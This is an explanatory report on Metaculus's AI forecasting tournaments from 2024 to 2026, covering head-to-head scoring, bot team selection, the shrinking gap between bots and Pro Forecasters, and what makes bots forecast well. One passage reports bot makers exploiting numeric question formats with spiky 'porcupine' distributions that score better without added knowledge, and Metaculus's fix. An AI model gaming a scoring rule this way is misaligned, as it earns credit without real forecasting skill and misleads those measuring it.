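# Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments: how bots compare with human forecasters

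## How do the tournaments work, and how are bots scored against people?

Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, runs a website where people assign probabilities to future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. Its users have made more than 3.2 million predictions on about 22,000 questions, according to Metaculus' page *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Since July 2024, Metaculus has also run tournaments for bots, which are programs that use one or more large language models to research a question and submit a forecast with no human involved in that forecast. In most seasons, it has paid ten Pro Forecasters (Pros), people with a strong record on the site and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly, to answer some of the same questions. Those seasons produce a ranking of the bots and a measure of the gap between the best bots and skilled human forecasters.

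christian and Aldred (2024), in *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, gave the original reasons. They judged AI forecasting to be well below human level, thought the gap was narrowing, and wanted to know how fast. They also saw forecasting as a good general test, because it takes several steps of reasoning and sound judgment, and because nobody can train a model on answers that do not exist yet. Rival claims soon gave the project more point. By that autumn the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had announced a bot that it described as superhuman, while the election forecaster Nate Silver doubted that AI would replace human forecasters soon. Metaculus sided with Silver, though it admitted that the bots in its first tournament were doing better than it had expected.

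The first four contests ran quarterly under the name AI Benchmarking Series, each with $30,000 in prizes. Since autumn 2025 there have been three seasons a year, each with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus introduced the current name, FutureEval, on 12 February 2026. FutureEval covers the bot tournaments, the human baselines and a running leaderboard that ranks language models on a fixed prompt.

### Why the questions are live

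The usual alternative to a live tournament is backtesting, which means testing a bot on questions whose answers are already known. Backtesting is fast because a developer can run a thousand old questions without waiting for events to happen, but the answers can leak. A language model may have seen the outcome in its training data, and a search restricted to old articles can still return a page that someone edited later. Live tournaments avoid this leakage because bots answer before the events happen.

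Leakage can also take a milder form, helping a model without revealing the answer. FutureSearch, a company that backtests language models, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches and found no terms whose relevance emerged only after the test dates. It still could not rule out an advantage, because the model's training ran closer to those dates. Even without knowing any outcomes, the model knew the news of spring 2026 better and could search more precisely. On live questions, such fresh knowledge is a legitimate strength, because the bot would have it in real use too.

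Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), published before the close results of that spring, disputed claims that bots already equal the best human forecasters. It objected that most of these claims rested on backtests that nobody had reliably reproduced on large sets of live questions. But live testing is slow, as a season lasts months and yields only about a hundred questions that bots and Pros both forecast.

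### One question from launch to score

Metaculus ran the spring 2026 season from 7 January to 15 April. 173 bots took part, of which outsiders built 111. The rest were Metac Bots, simple baseline programs that Metaculus itself runs. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, which left 297 to score. The Pros answered 99 of those.

The questions came in three formats. For a binary question, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was), a forecaster gives a single probability. For a numeric question, such as the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 ($4.103 a gallon), a forecaster submits a probability distribution. For a multiple-choice question, a forecaster divides 100% between the options. One such question was where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, with the options "first", "second or third" (the correct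 answer), "fourth to tenth" and "lower".

Suppose Metaculus's weekly draw had also picked the Anthropic question for the Pros. The Pros get a private copy and three days to read, post forecasts, see one another's numbers and argue in the comments. For the last hour and a half of those three days, the question is also open in the bot tournament, where a new question appears every two hours, day and night. Each bot fetches the text through the site's API (which lets programs exchange data with the site), searches for news and sends back a probability. Neither group can see the other's forecasts. Both copies then close, and only the forecasts standing at closing count. Metaculus calculates the scores once the answer is known in May.

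### The head-to-head score

To compare the two sides Metaculus uses a head-to-head score. Write *b* for the probability of Yes that the bot side gave, *p* for the Pros' probability, and ln for the natural logarithm:

- If the answer is Yes, the score is 100 × ln(*b* / *p*).
- If the answer is No, the score is 100 × ln((1 − *b*) / (1 − *p*)).

In either case, the ratio compares the probabilities the two sides gave to what happened. A score of zero means they gave it the same probability, and a negative score means the bots did worse. For multiple-choice questions, the ratio uses the probabilities each side gave the correct option, and for numeric questions, it uses the probability density each side's distribution had at the true value.

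Because the score is logarithmic, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is *q* and submits a forecast of *b*, the expected score rises and falls with *q* ln *b* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *b*), which is greatest when *b* equals *q*. The logarithm also penalizes confident errors heavily. Against an opponent at 50%, a forecast of 10% for something that then happens loses 161 points, and a forecast of 1% loses 391.

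In the last quarter of 2024, a single bot, pgodzinai, represented the bots against the Pros. One question was whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would stay at or above the highest temperature in Anchorage, Alaska. The bot put the probability at 12%, while the Pros put it at 86%. Miami's low stayed above Anchorage's high, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12 / 0.86), or −196.9, its worst result against the Pros that season.

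The other question was whether Nvidia, the chipmaker, would have the largest market value of any company at the end of the year. The bot gave 3%, the Pros gave 72%, and the answer was No. The bot therefore scored 100 × ln(0.97 / 0.28), or +124.3. But its notes listed Nvidia's value as $1.2 trillion when it was about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and the better analysis but still lost heavily. Luck can outweigh skill on a single question, so only averages over many questions mean much, and even those have wide margins of error.

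*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) illustrates what an average score of about −11 means. If the true chance of every event is 50%, a forecaster who randomly says 28% or 72% loses about 11 points per question to a perfect forecaster, who always says 50%. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who randomly says 1.4% or 30% loses about the same. By the same arithmetic, for events at 50%, a forecaster who says 21% or 79% loses about 20 points per question, and one who says 42% or 58% loses about 1.3. The Pros' average lead shrank from roughly 20 points to roughly 1.3 between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026.

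Metaculus uses the spot peer score to rank many forecasters at once. It is in effect a forecaster's average head-to-head score against everyone else on the question. "Spot" means that it counts only the forecast at one moment, here the closing time. All participants' scores on a question sum to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. A bot's score also depends on its opponents, so scoring 15 points against weak bots is less impressive than scoring 15 against Pros.

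### How the teams are chosen and combined

With 173 bots competing, a few would beat the Pros on any hundred questions by chance. Metaculus compared this to coin tosses. If you toss 100 fair coins five times each, about three will land heads every time. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, Metaculus makes one main comparison, between a team of bots and a team of Pros, and chooses the bots by their performance on a separate set of questions.

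In spring 2026, the bot team consisted of the ten bots with the highest total spot peer scores on the questions that the Pros had not answered. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, compared this way of choosing a team to a qualification tournament, since the Pros were also chosen for their earlier results. Using the total instead of the average keeps out a bot that answered only a few questions and got lucky.

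Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts by the same rules. On a binary question, it takes the median of the ten members' forecasts. On a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. On a numeric question, it averages the ten distributions. If a bot misses a question, for instance because its model provider is down, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the remaining bots.

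### What changed between seasons

Scores from different seasons are hard to compare because the size of the bot team has changed. In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus took the ten best bots on the bot-only questions, tested teams of different sizes on those same questions, and kept the most accurate, a team of nine. It later found a calculation error and determined that the team of ten should have won, but this made no material difference. A quarter later, the same procedure picked a single bot, pgodzinai, which was compared with the median of ten people and had no teammates to offset its errors. Since the start of 2025, the team has always had ten members. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) used a team of ten even though 274 bots competed.

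The question formats also changed. In 2024, all questions were binary. To ask about a quantity, Metaculus wrote a separate question for each threshold (will it exceed 1, will it exceed 2). Because the answers to these questions are correlated, it gave each question in a group of *N* a weight of log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1), so three linked questions counted as one and a half. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, and the shared questions have carried full weight since then. Metaculus notes that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on these newer formats, so part of the wider gap in 2025 may be due to the questions rather than the bots.

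Metaculus has also changed how it picks the questions that Pros and bots share. In late 2024 it chose somewhat harder and more uncertain ones. In the first quarter of 2025 its staff picked them by hand, for variety and to avoid linked outcomes. By the second quarter it was drawing them at random from each week's list, with some limits on spacing, and it did the same in spring 2026. These choices can affect the size of the gap between Pros and bots, because two competent forecasters give almost the same number on a nearly certain question and score close to zero against each other. Their scores can differ more on uncertain questions.

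Bots had 24 hours for each question when the series launched, one hour in early 2025, two hours in the following quarter and an hour and a half in spring 2026. Humans have had between one and three days. Metaculus ran a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but its record of bots against Pros skips from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026.

### Unequal conditions

Bots and Pros also work under different conditions within a season. Pros have three days to forecast and bots have ninety minutes, but this probably matters little because a program can read dozens of articles in a few minutes. Money has limited many bot makers more than time. In the second quarter of 2025, most of them did not use o3, the best model in Metaculus's own tests, because of its cost. Metaculus now helps by offering free credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Metaculus, 2026).

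Pros probably gain more from seeing one another's forecasts than from using AI tools. A Pro who has missed a report can learn of it from a colleague before the question closes, whereas the ten bots don't communicate, and their forecasts are combined only by taking the median. When Metaculus asked Pros what had helped them improve, they put learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's forecasting patterns ahead of AI tools. The human benchmark is therefore a practised team, some of whom use AI, and is harder to beat than ten people forecasting alone.

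Other differences favour the bots. They answer at the very end of the Pros' window, with access to the latest news, while a Pro who forecast on the first day has to come back and update. Bots also have finer control over numeric forecasts, because they send their distribution through the API as a list of 201 points, whereas a person has to shape a curve by clicking on a screen.

Some bot makers found a way to exploit this. One question in spring 2026 was how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, on a range from 0 to 150. If that range is divided into 200 equal slices, about 50 of them contain no whole number and so cannot contain the answer. A bot can move the probability from those slices to the others. This produces a spiky forecast, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution", and it scores better than a smooth curve even though the bot knows nothing more about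 Airbus.

Metaculus has dealt with this in two ways. For the spring season, it lowered the maximum probability a bot can put in one slice from 0.59 to 0.2, the same limit people face on screen, according to its announcement, *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. When Metaculus finds that a question has only whole-number answers, it also converts the question to a discrete format with one slot for each possible outcome. The Airbus question ended up with 152 slots, one for each number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher.

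## How large is the gap between bots and professional forecasters?

The Pros had the higher average score in all six comparisons that Metaculus ran between 2024 and 2026. They led by 9 to 20 points per question in the first four and by about one point or less in the last two.

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% interval | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 (weighted) |
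| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 (weighted) |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | – |

A score of −20.03 means the bot team typically gave about 41% to an outcome that the Pros gave 50%. A score of −1.25 means it gave 49.4%, and a score of −0.26 means it gave 49.9%.

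The 95% interval shows how far luck could have moved the average. Metaculus counts a season as a clear win for the Pros only if the whole interval lies below zero, as it did in the third quarter of 2024 and the first two quarters of 2025. In the last quarter of 2024, the Pros led by 8.9 points, but the interval extended slightly above zero.

The summer interval was calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two teams were equal. A value of 0.935 implies a standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) of a little over 3 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The p-value for the change between spring and summer, 0.784, implies almost the same standard error. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring one, but less certain.

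The bots improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. This improvement is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. There is no comparison for autumn 2025, so it is unclear whether the gap closed gradually or in one jump.

### What the bots got wrong in 2024

A well-informed forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that go on to happen than to events that don't. Liptay measured this difference, called discrimination, for the third quarter of 2024. The Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions whose answer was Yes than on those whose answer was No. For the bot team, the difference was 21 points. In the fourth quarter, the difference was 44 points for the Pros and 26 for pgodzinai, the bot used to represent the whole bot team. On questions whose answer was Yes, pgodzinai's forecasts averaged 50%.

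The third-quarter bots also overestimated how likely events were. Events they put at about 29% happened 12% of the time. This is a problem of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Liptay noted that a simple adjustment could reduce it, such as lowering every 30% forecast to 20%. Weak discrimination, or difficulty telling events that will happen from those that won't, is harder to fix. If a bot gives 30% to one event of each kind, no formula applied to its forecasts can separate them, so the bot needs better information or reasoning.

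By the end of 2024, pgodzinai was about as well calibrated as the Pros but still trailed them by 8.9 points. The bots' worst errors had also changed from overestimates to underestimates. In the third quarter, the bot team's five worst results against the Pros came from forecasts of 70% to 75% for events that did not happen, while pgodzinai's five worst in the fourth quarter came from forecasts of 12% to 23% for events that did. Five questions selected for being the worst are weak evidence of a pattern, but the calibration curves changed in the same direction.

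The bots still had calibration problems. Metaculus later recalibrated bot forecasts from the first half of 2025 by applying the same formula to every probability. This lowered the bots' Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. These gains are small, given that a forecaster who always says 50% on binary questions scores 0.25.

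Some of the bots' probabilities also contradicted one another. For example, Metaculus asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be above $1.5 trillion on 29 September 2024, whether it would be above $2 trillion, and whether it would be between the two. The first probability must equal the sum of the other two. On sets of questions like this, the sum averaged 1.02 times the required figure for the Pros and 1.24 times for the bot team. At that ratio, a bot team that gave 50% to "above $1.5 trillion" would give the other two outcomes a total of about 62%. Most individual bots were considerably less consistent.

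### Where the bots lost points in 2025

Once the tournaments included numeric and multiple-choice questions, the bot team's average score against the Pros varied widely by format:

| Season | Binary | Numeric | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 | −8.7 | −37.5 |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 | −23.2 | −32.9 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 | +3.47 | −5.02 |

In the first quarter of 2025, only 24 of the questions Wilson and Bash could compare were multiple-choice. These made up a quarter of the total but accounted for more than half of all the points the bots lost.

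Technical errors were probably part of the reason, along with poor judgment. One bot maker told Metaculus that about 30% of the bot's individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, usually because the language model returned numbers in an invalid order. Another bot's biggest loss came from mishandling a question with units in millions. In the second quarter, Metaculus left the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions out of the prompt for its own Metac Bots, three of which were in the ten-member team. Such errors can lose a bot many points on one question, and a programmer can fix them without improving the bot's judgment.

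In spring 2026, the bots outscored the professionals on numeric questions, where finer control over the shape of their forecast distributions may have helped. They trailed by about 2.8 points per question across the 63 binary and nine multiple-choice questions, more than twice their overall deficit. Metaculus puts little weight on these breakdowns because nine multiple-choice questions, or even 27 numeric ones, are too few to rule out luck.

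### Why the gap did not shrink before 2026

Language models improved quickly between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but the bot team's last two scores in that period were worse than its first two. Metaculus considered whether luck, the new question formats or stronger Pros could explain this.

Luck alone could explain the differences between the four scores. Metaculus pointed out that the true gap might have been 15 points throughout. A weighted average of the scores is −14.9, and if the gap had been constant, there would have been about a 30% chance of the scores differing at least as much as they did.

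The new formats also account for much of the decline. On binary questions alone, the four scores are −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8, and the apparent setback at the start of 2025 almost disappears. The second quarter still looks somewhat worse than the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

It is harder to tell whether the Pros improved, because there is no fixed human benchmark to compare them with. The Pros themselves thought teamwork had helped them. The other evidence is indirect and comes from a Metac Bot that ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in every season. It placed 4th of 55 bots, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If other bots were overtaking it but not catching up with the Pros, then either the Pros must have been improving too or the questions must have become harder for bots.

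This control has several weaknesses. OpenAI changed the GPT-4o model slightly over the year, and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and parts of its prompt. A rank also depends on who else enters. A second control, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, placed 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th, a much less regular decline. An old model can also fall in rank without any rival improving, because its training data goes out of date. Metaculus found only weak evidence that bots had improved on binary questions during that year. The evidence that Pros improved is weaker than the evidence for luck or the new formats, both of which the scores support directly.

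### Why a small gap does not prove equality

Metaculus announced the results for the last quarter of 2024 under the headline "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The score had moved from −11.3 to −8.9, a change only a third as large as its standard error. Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to how Metaculus presented the results. One wanted the summary to give the size of the difference instead of its statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of questions. The other had skimmed the summary and taken "not significant" to mean that bots were nearly as good as Pros, then realized on a slower reading that a study with a single question could have produced the same statement. Metaculus agreed that the title was "a bit dramatic" and accepted the point about size, though it still found −8.9 impressive.

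The readers were right about that quarter, and the measured gap doubled over the next two quarters. Wilson (2026) used a similar headline for the spring results, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, with far stronger evidence that the gap had narrowed. But the readers' warning still applies to the claim that the gap is now zero.

For spring, Metaculus reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247, which counts only differences in the Pros' favour. Summer's p-value of 0.935 is two-sided, and the spring equivalent is about 0.49. Both two-sided figures mean only that equal teams would often produce differences this large, and they do not give the probability that the teams are equal. Teams with a small real difference would often produce such differences too, and Metaculus warned against reading the spring result as a tie.

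The spring interval makes it possible to work out how many questions it would take to settle the matter. Its half-width is 3.62 points over 99 questions, which implies that the scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Suppose the true gap is 1.25 points and the aim is an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of questions needed is

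*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.15² / 1.25² ≈ 1,650

Here 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% chance of reaching it. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting enough questions to have that chance of detecting a 1.25-point gap would take more than five years, by which time the bots would be running on entirely different models. With 99 questions, the chance is only about one in ten. A single season like spring 2026 has enough questions to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points or more, such as the Pros' lead in 2025, but not the difference between two closely matched teams.

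If the gap was the same in both seasons of 2026, combining them gives a slightly better estimate of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. A Pro lead of four points is still possible, as is a bot lead of two. The combined result could therefore count as a draw for someone who ignores differences under five points, but not for someone who cares about a difference of two.

Scores on individual questions also varied much less in spring 2026. The intervals imply a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with between about 40 and 57 in the first four comparisons. The two teams were therefore giving much more similar forecasts on each question, rather than having large wins and losses that cancelled out. Better bots may not be the whole reason, because questions with more obvious answers would also make the forecasts more similar.

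### Why the Pros won most questions but barely led

The Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions in spring 2026 but finished only 1.25 points ahead on average. Metaculus explained that many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'. If the Pros' average win had been 10 points, the bots' average win would have been about 14.

Logarithmic scoring can easily produce this pattern when one side makes more extreme forecasts. In late 2024, the lowest fifth of the Pros' forecasts averaged 2%, while the lowest fifth of the bot pgodzinai's averaged 7%. On a question with those two forecasts, the bot would lose 5 points if the event didn't happen and gain 125 if it did. The two would come out level if such events happened 4% of the time, even though the Pros would win 96% of the questions. Liptay had found cases of this in the third quarter of 2024, when the bots' five best results all came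 on questions where the Pros were at least 89% confident and wrong. The Pros were not overconfident in general, since their forecasts that quarter were reasonably well calibrated, and even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten forecasts made with 90% confidence.

The Pros' lead in spring 2026 looks even larger in the individual rankings than in the share of questions won. Metaculus ranked every Pro and every bot by total spot peer score on the shared questions, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, narrowly outscored the lowest-ranked Pro. In both 2025 comparisons, all ten Pros finished above every bot.

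But a ranking does not show how far apart the competitors are. The ninth Pro averaged 20.57 points per question and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49. The interval around GreeneiBot2's average, 14.43 to 26.54, covers the averages of all ten Pros. Ranking by total also penalizes missed questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 points, a higher average than six of the Pros, but it came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Those missed questions would have lowered the bot team's score far less than they lowered Preseen-Chestnut's own total.

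Combining forecasts probably also helps the bots more than the Pros, who have already learned from one another by the time a question closes. The spring results fit this explanation. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, whereas teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Adding weaker bots eventually made the team less accurate. In spring, this began once the team had more than ten members. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same deficit as the nine-bot team of 2024.

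Individual bots ranked higher in summer than in spring. Wilson found that four Pros outranked every bot, down from nine in spring, and that four bots placed in the top ten. Some of that rise may be luck, since about 100 more bots competed while the number of Pros stayed at ten.

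## What makes one bot forecast better than another?

A bot's maker picks one or more language models and writes the scaffolding around them, the code that organizes searches, prompts, repeated forecasts and corrections. In the first year of the tournaments, the choice of model seemed to matter much more than the scaffolding. Since autumn 2025, the best scaffolded bots have pulled ahead of simple ones, though newer models may explain part of their lead.

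### A simple bot and an elaborate one

Metaculus's own Metac Bots are very simple. Each one searches the news, usually through AskNews, and puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question, its background, the exact resolution criteria and the date. It runs the prompt five times and submits one combined answer.

In the prompt, the model plays a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for these tournaments, where No often means that nothing happened. By Metaculus's count, 67% of the binary questions resolved No in spring 2026, and 80% did in the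 second quarter of 2025.

GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, does far more research. According to its maker's description, which Metaculus published, it queries AskNews, two Perplexity research models and GPT-5's web search in parallel. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question and has GPT-5 read them. For numeric questions, it builds a distribution that can include spikes. It checks every forecast against the site's rules and combines several runs. Metaculus does not claim that any of these parts explains the win. The win is also uncertain, because GreeneiBot2's average of 18.9 points per question has an interval from 15.2 to 22.6, and the tenth-placed bot's interval reaches 18.6.

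### The model or the scaffolding?

The GPT-4o bot's fall from 4th place to 82nd suggests that bots on newer models were overtaking it, but rank can exaggerate a decline. A bot that joins late starts with zero points, near the middle of the table, so it moves every bot with a negative total down a place before it has made any forecasts. A weak bot that drops out early with a small negative total can also finish above one that stayed and kept losing points. Outdated training data can also hurt performance. Metaculus noted in its review of the field that performance on a benchmark called Daily Oracle fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones.

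Comparing simple and elaborate bots within one season avoids some of these problems. The simple Metac Bots placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four seasons, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered most and that scaffolding helped only slightly. But the Metac Bot that placed 2nd, in the second quarter of 2025, used the expensive o3 model, so many of the elaborate bots it beat used weaker models.

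Comparisons on the same model are fairer, and that season they showed at best a modest advantage from scaffolding. The winner, Panshul42, wrote separate research reports on historical rates and on the details of the case, then collected five forecasts from three models. It scored 5,899 points in total, compared with 5,131 for the simple o3 bot, a difference within the margin of error. TomL2bot, whose maker had written the original Metac Bot prompts while working at Metaculus, averaged 9.5 points per question on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 4.6 for the Metac Bot on that model. Their confidence intervals also overlapped, and Metaculus found few other bots that beat their simple counterparts.

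By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. The best standard Metac Bot came 14th of 134 that season and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has a frontier model. Part of the reason is that differences between bots' results can't come from a model they all use.

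Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the top five scaffolded bots beat a simple bot on the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models on a fixed prompt were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots' lead equals 5.6 to 12.2 months of progress, with a midpoint of about nine. The estimate describes the best scaffolding rather than the typical kind, and it is probably somewhat high even for that, because the top five bots in any season owe part of their lead to luck.

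The Spring 2026 results are harder to interpret because outside makers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-ranked bots whose makers answered the survey used GPT-5.4, whereas the best Metac Bot used GPT-5.1. Some of the gap between them may therefore come from the difference in models.

A newer model is not always a better forecaster. When Metaculus ranked its own bots against one another that spring, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort averaged 11.3 points, GPT-5.2 with the same setting averaged 8.6, and o3, the leading model a year earlier, averaged 8.5. The intervals around these averages are wide enough that the true order could be different.

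Rewriting the prompt has had mixed results. Metaculus used an automated process to find a prompt that brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the Community Prediction, the combined forecast of the site's users, than the standard prompt did. But on live questions in autumn 2025, the new prompt averaged 2.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the standard one. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among the Metac Bots, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at its ordinary reasoning setting.

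### More reasoning and more research

Many language models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 6.2 to 8.9. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. The true probability is higher, because all the models answered the same questions and a lucky run could affect several comparisons at once. Results were mixed a year earlier, when o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with more reasoning but o3 did worse.

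The choice of search provider has shown no consistent effect. In spring 2026, eleven Metac Bots ran on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but found information in different ways. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points and AskNews 3.2, and their intervals overlapped almost entirely. In an earlier analysis of three seasons, a different provider scored highest each season.

The test had little chance of separating two good search engines, because it could not clearly separate searching from not searching. One of the eleven bots did no research, and its interval still overlapped with that of AskNews. Other evidence suggests that research matters a great deal. When the developers of another bot, AIA Forecaster, removed search in a live test, its Brier score, where lower is better, became 3.6 times as high, according to Metaculus. They also found that agentic search, in which the model reads some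 results and then decides what to look for next, beat a single round of searching. A Metac Bot modified to search this way came 10th in autumn 2025, four places above the best standard one.

### Correcting probabilities afterwards

Some makers adjust a bot's forecasts with a formula before submitting them. A common method, Platt scaling, turns a forecast *p* into a new forecast *p*′ by the rule

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c*

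The bot's maker fits *a* and *c* to past questions. Forecasts move away from 50% if *a* is above 1 and towards it if *a* is below 1, while *c* shifts all of them towards Yes or No. If *a* is 1.5 and *c* is zero, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%.

Metaculus found small gains from such recalibration, but small gains can decide a close comparison. Phan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to 177 questions that had already resolved, which improved their bot's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the correction moved the bot from behind the crowd to ahead of it. However, Metaculus pointed out that nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd.

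A formula fitted to one season can also make forecasts worse in the next. Correcting for the bots' overestimates in the third quarter of 2024 would have worsened their underestimates in the fourth.

Capping is a cruder safeguard, in which the maker sets a highest and lowest probability that the bot may submit. Suppose a bot's forecast is 99.9% and its cap is 97%. Under the logarithmic score, the cap lowers the bot's score by 3 points if the forecast is right and raises it by 340 if the forecast is wrong, so the cap improves the bot's average score if such forecasts fail more than about 0.9% of the time. Several makers have reported bots that misread an open question as already settled and submitted a near-certain answer.

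### Why a few strong bots beat one, and many do worse

Small teams of bots came closer to the Pros in spring 2026 than the top bot did alone. Averaging helps because different bots make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If *n* equally good bots each have an error variance of *s*², and the correlation between any two bots' errors is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

*s*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

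Adding bots shrinks only the second term. Two bots achieve half of the possible improvement, and ten achieve 90%. The first term, the error that the bots share, may well be large, since many bots run on the same few models and read the same news. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring 2026, included the model Grok partly because its forecasts correlate less with those of the other models.

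The formula assumes that the bots are equally good, but a larger team soon has to include weaker ones. Suppose ten strong bots all give an event 5%, and twenty weaker ones are spread evenly between 10% and 30%. The median of all thirty is about 15%, because most of the bots are weak. If the event does not happen, the team of thirty scores 11 points worse than the ten strong bots alone. The real teams followed this pattern. In spring 2026 their accuracy stopped falling at around 50 bots, and in summer Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

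### What bot makers report

After each season, Metaculus surveys bot makers about their methods and compares the answers with their bots' scores. The results have changed a lot between surveys. The table shows correlations with performance, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Bots compared in autumn | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | all respondents | +0.19 |
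| Capping forecasts | +0.48 | prize winners only | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | +0.38 | prize winners only | +0.02 |
| Testing against the Community Prediction | −0.32 | prize winners only | +0.17 |
| Development time | +0.08 | all respondents | +0.32 |

Combining several forecasts has also had mixed results. In the survey of 19 prize winners from the second quarter of 2025, bot makers who combined forecasts scored about 1,800 points more over the season than those who didn't. In spring 2026, the correlation between combining forecasts and score was slightly negative, at −0.19.

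Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* tests 33 features from the spring 2026 survey. Four passed the usual 5% significance threshold: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, checking similar questions or prediction markets, scraping web pages, and spending more hours on development. One or two would be expected to pass by chance even if none of the features mattered. Using GPT-5.4 had the smallest p-value, 0.007. The correction for multiple tests multiplies this by the number of tests, which raises it to about 0.24, so none of the 33 features remained significant.

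The survey is too small to rule out useful effects. With about 42 bots, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.3 to pass the 5% threshold, even before any correction. Winners were also overrepresented because they had to respond to collect their prizes. They made up 62% of the respondents Metaculus analysed but only 28% of the participants. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what separates decent bots from bad ones.

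Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning bot builders for *Programming Prescience*, which does not name their competition. Many had added complex features that brought little or no improvement. One builder's bot made 54 predictions per question by splitting low, middle and high scenarios into further low, middle and high versions. Another builder weighted eight predictions by the model's stated confidence, then had to rescale the weights because the model nearly always gave a confidence between 50 and 80. Both bots were among the less competitive in the group. A builder with a top-five bot called complexity "unintuitively bad" and found that elaborate forecasting steps did worse than letting the model forecast without them.

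That same builder put great effort into research. On a question about how many cities a website listed, the bot took an image of the page and counted 29 dots on a map. It found that the page dated from 2022 and that its author, according to LinkedIn, had since changed jobs. An update looked unlikely, so the bot put 90% on 29, and the builder was pleased with the result. Other builders described research as a bottleneck, because useful data is often behind access restrictions or in interactive dashboards that search engines don't index. In the spring survey, makers who had concentrated on research over reasoning had slightly better scores, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

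These accounts come only from prize winners, and most of the builders had no reliable way to measure what each feature contributed. Only two described backtesting. One builder estimated that a rigorous test would cost $100, at about $1 per question, and called results from 30 to 100 questions "really noisy". Tournament scores are also noisy. The best Metac Bot's average in spring 2026 had a margin of error of about 4 points either way after 295 questions, which implies about 7 after 100. Running two versions of a bot on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but a builder could still easily discard a change that adds two points or keep a harmful one.

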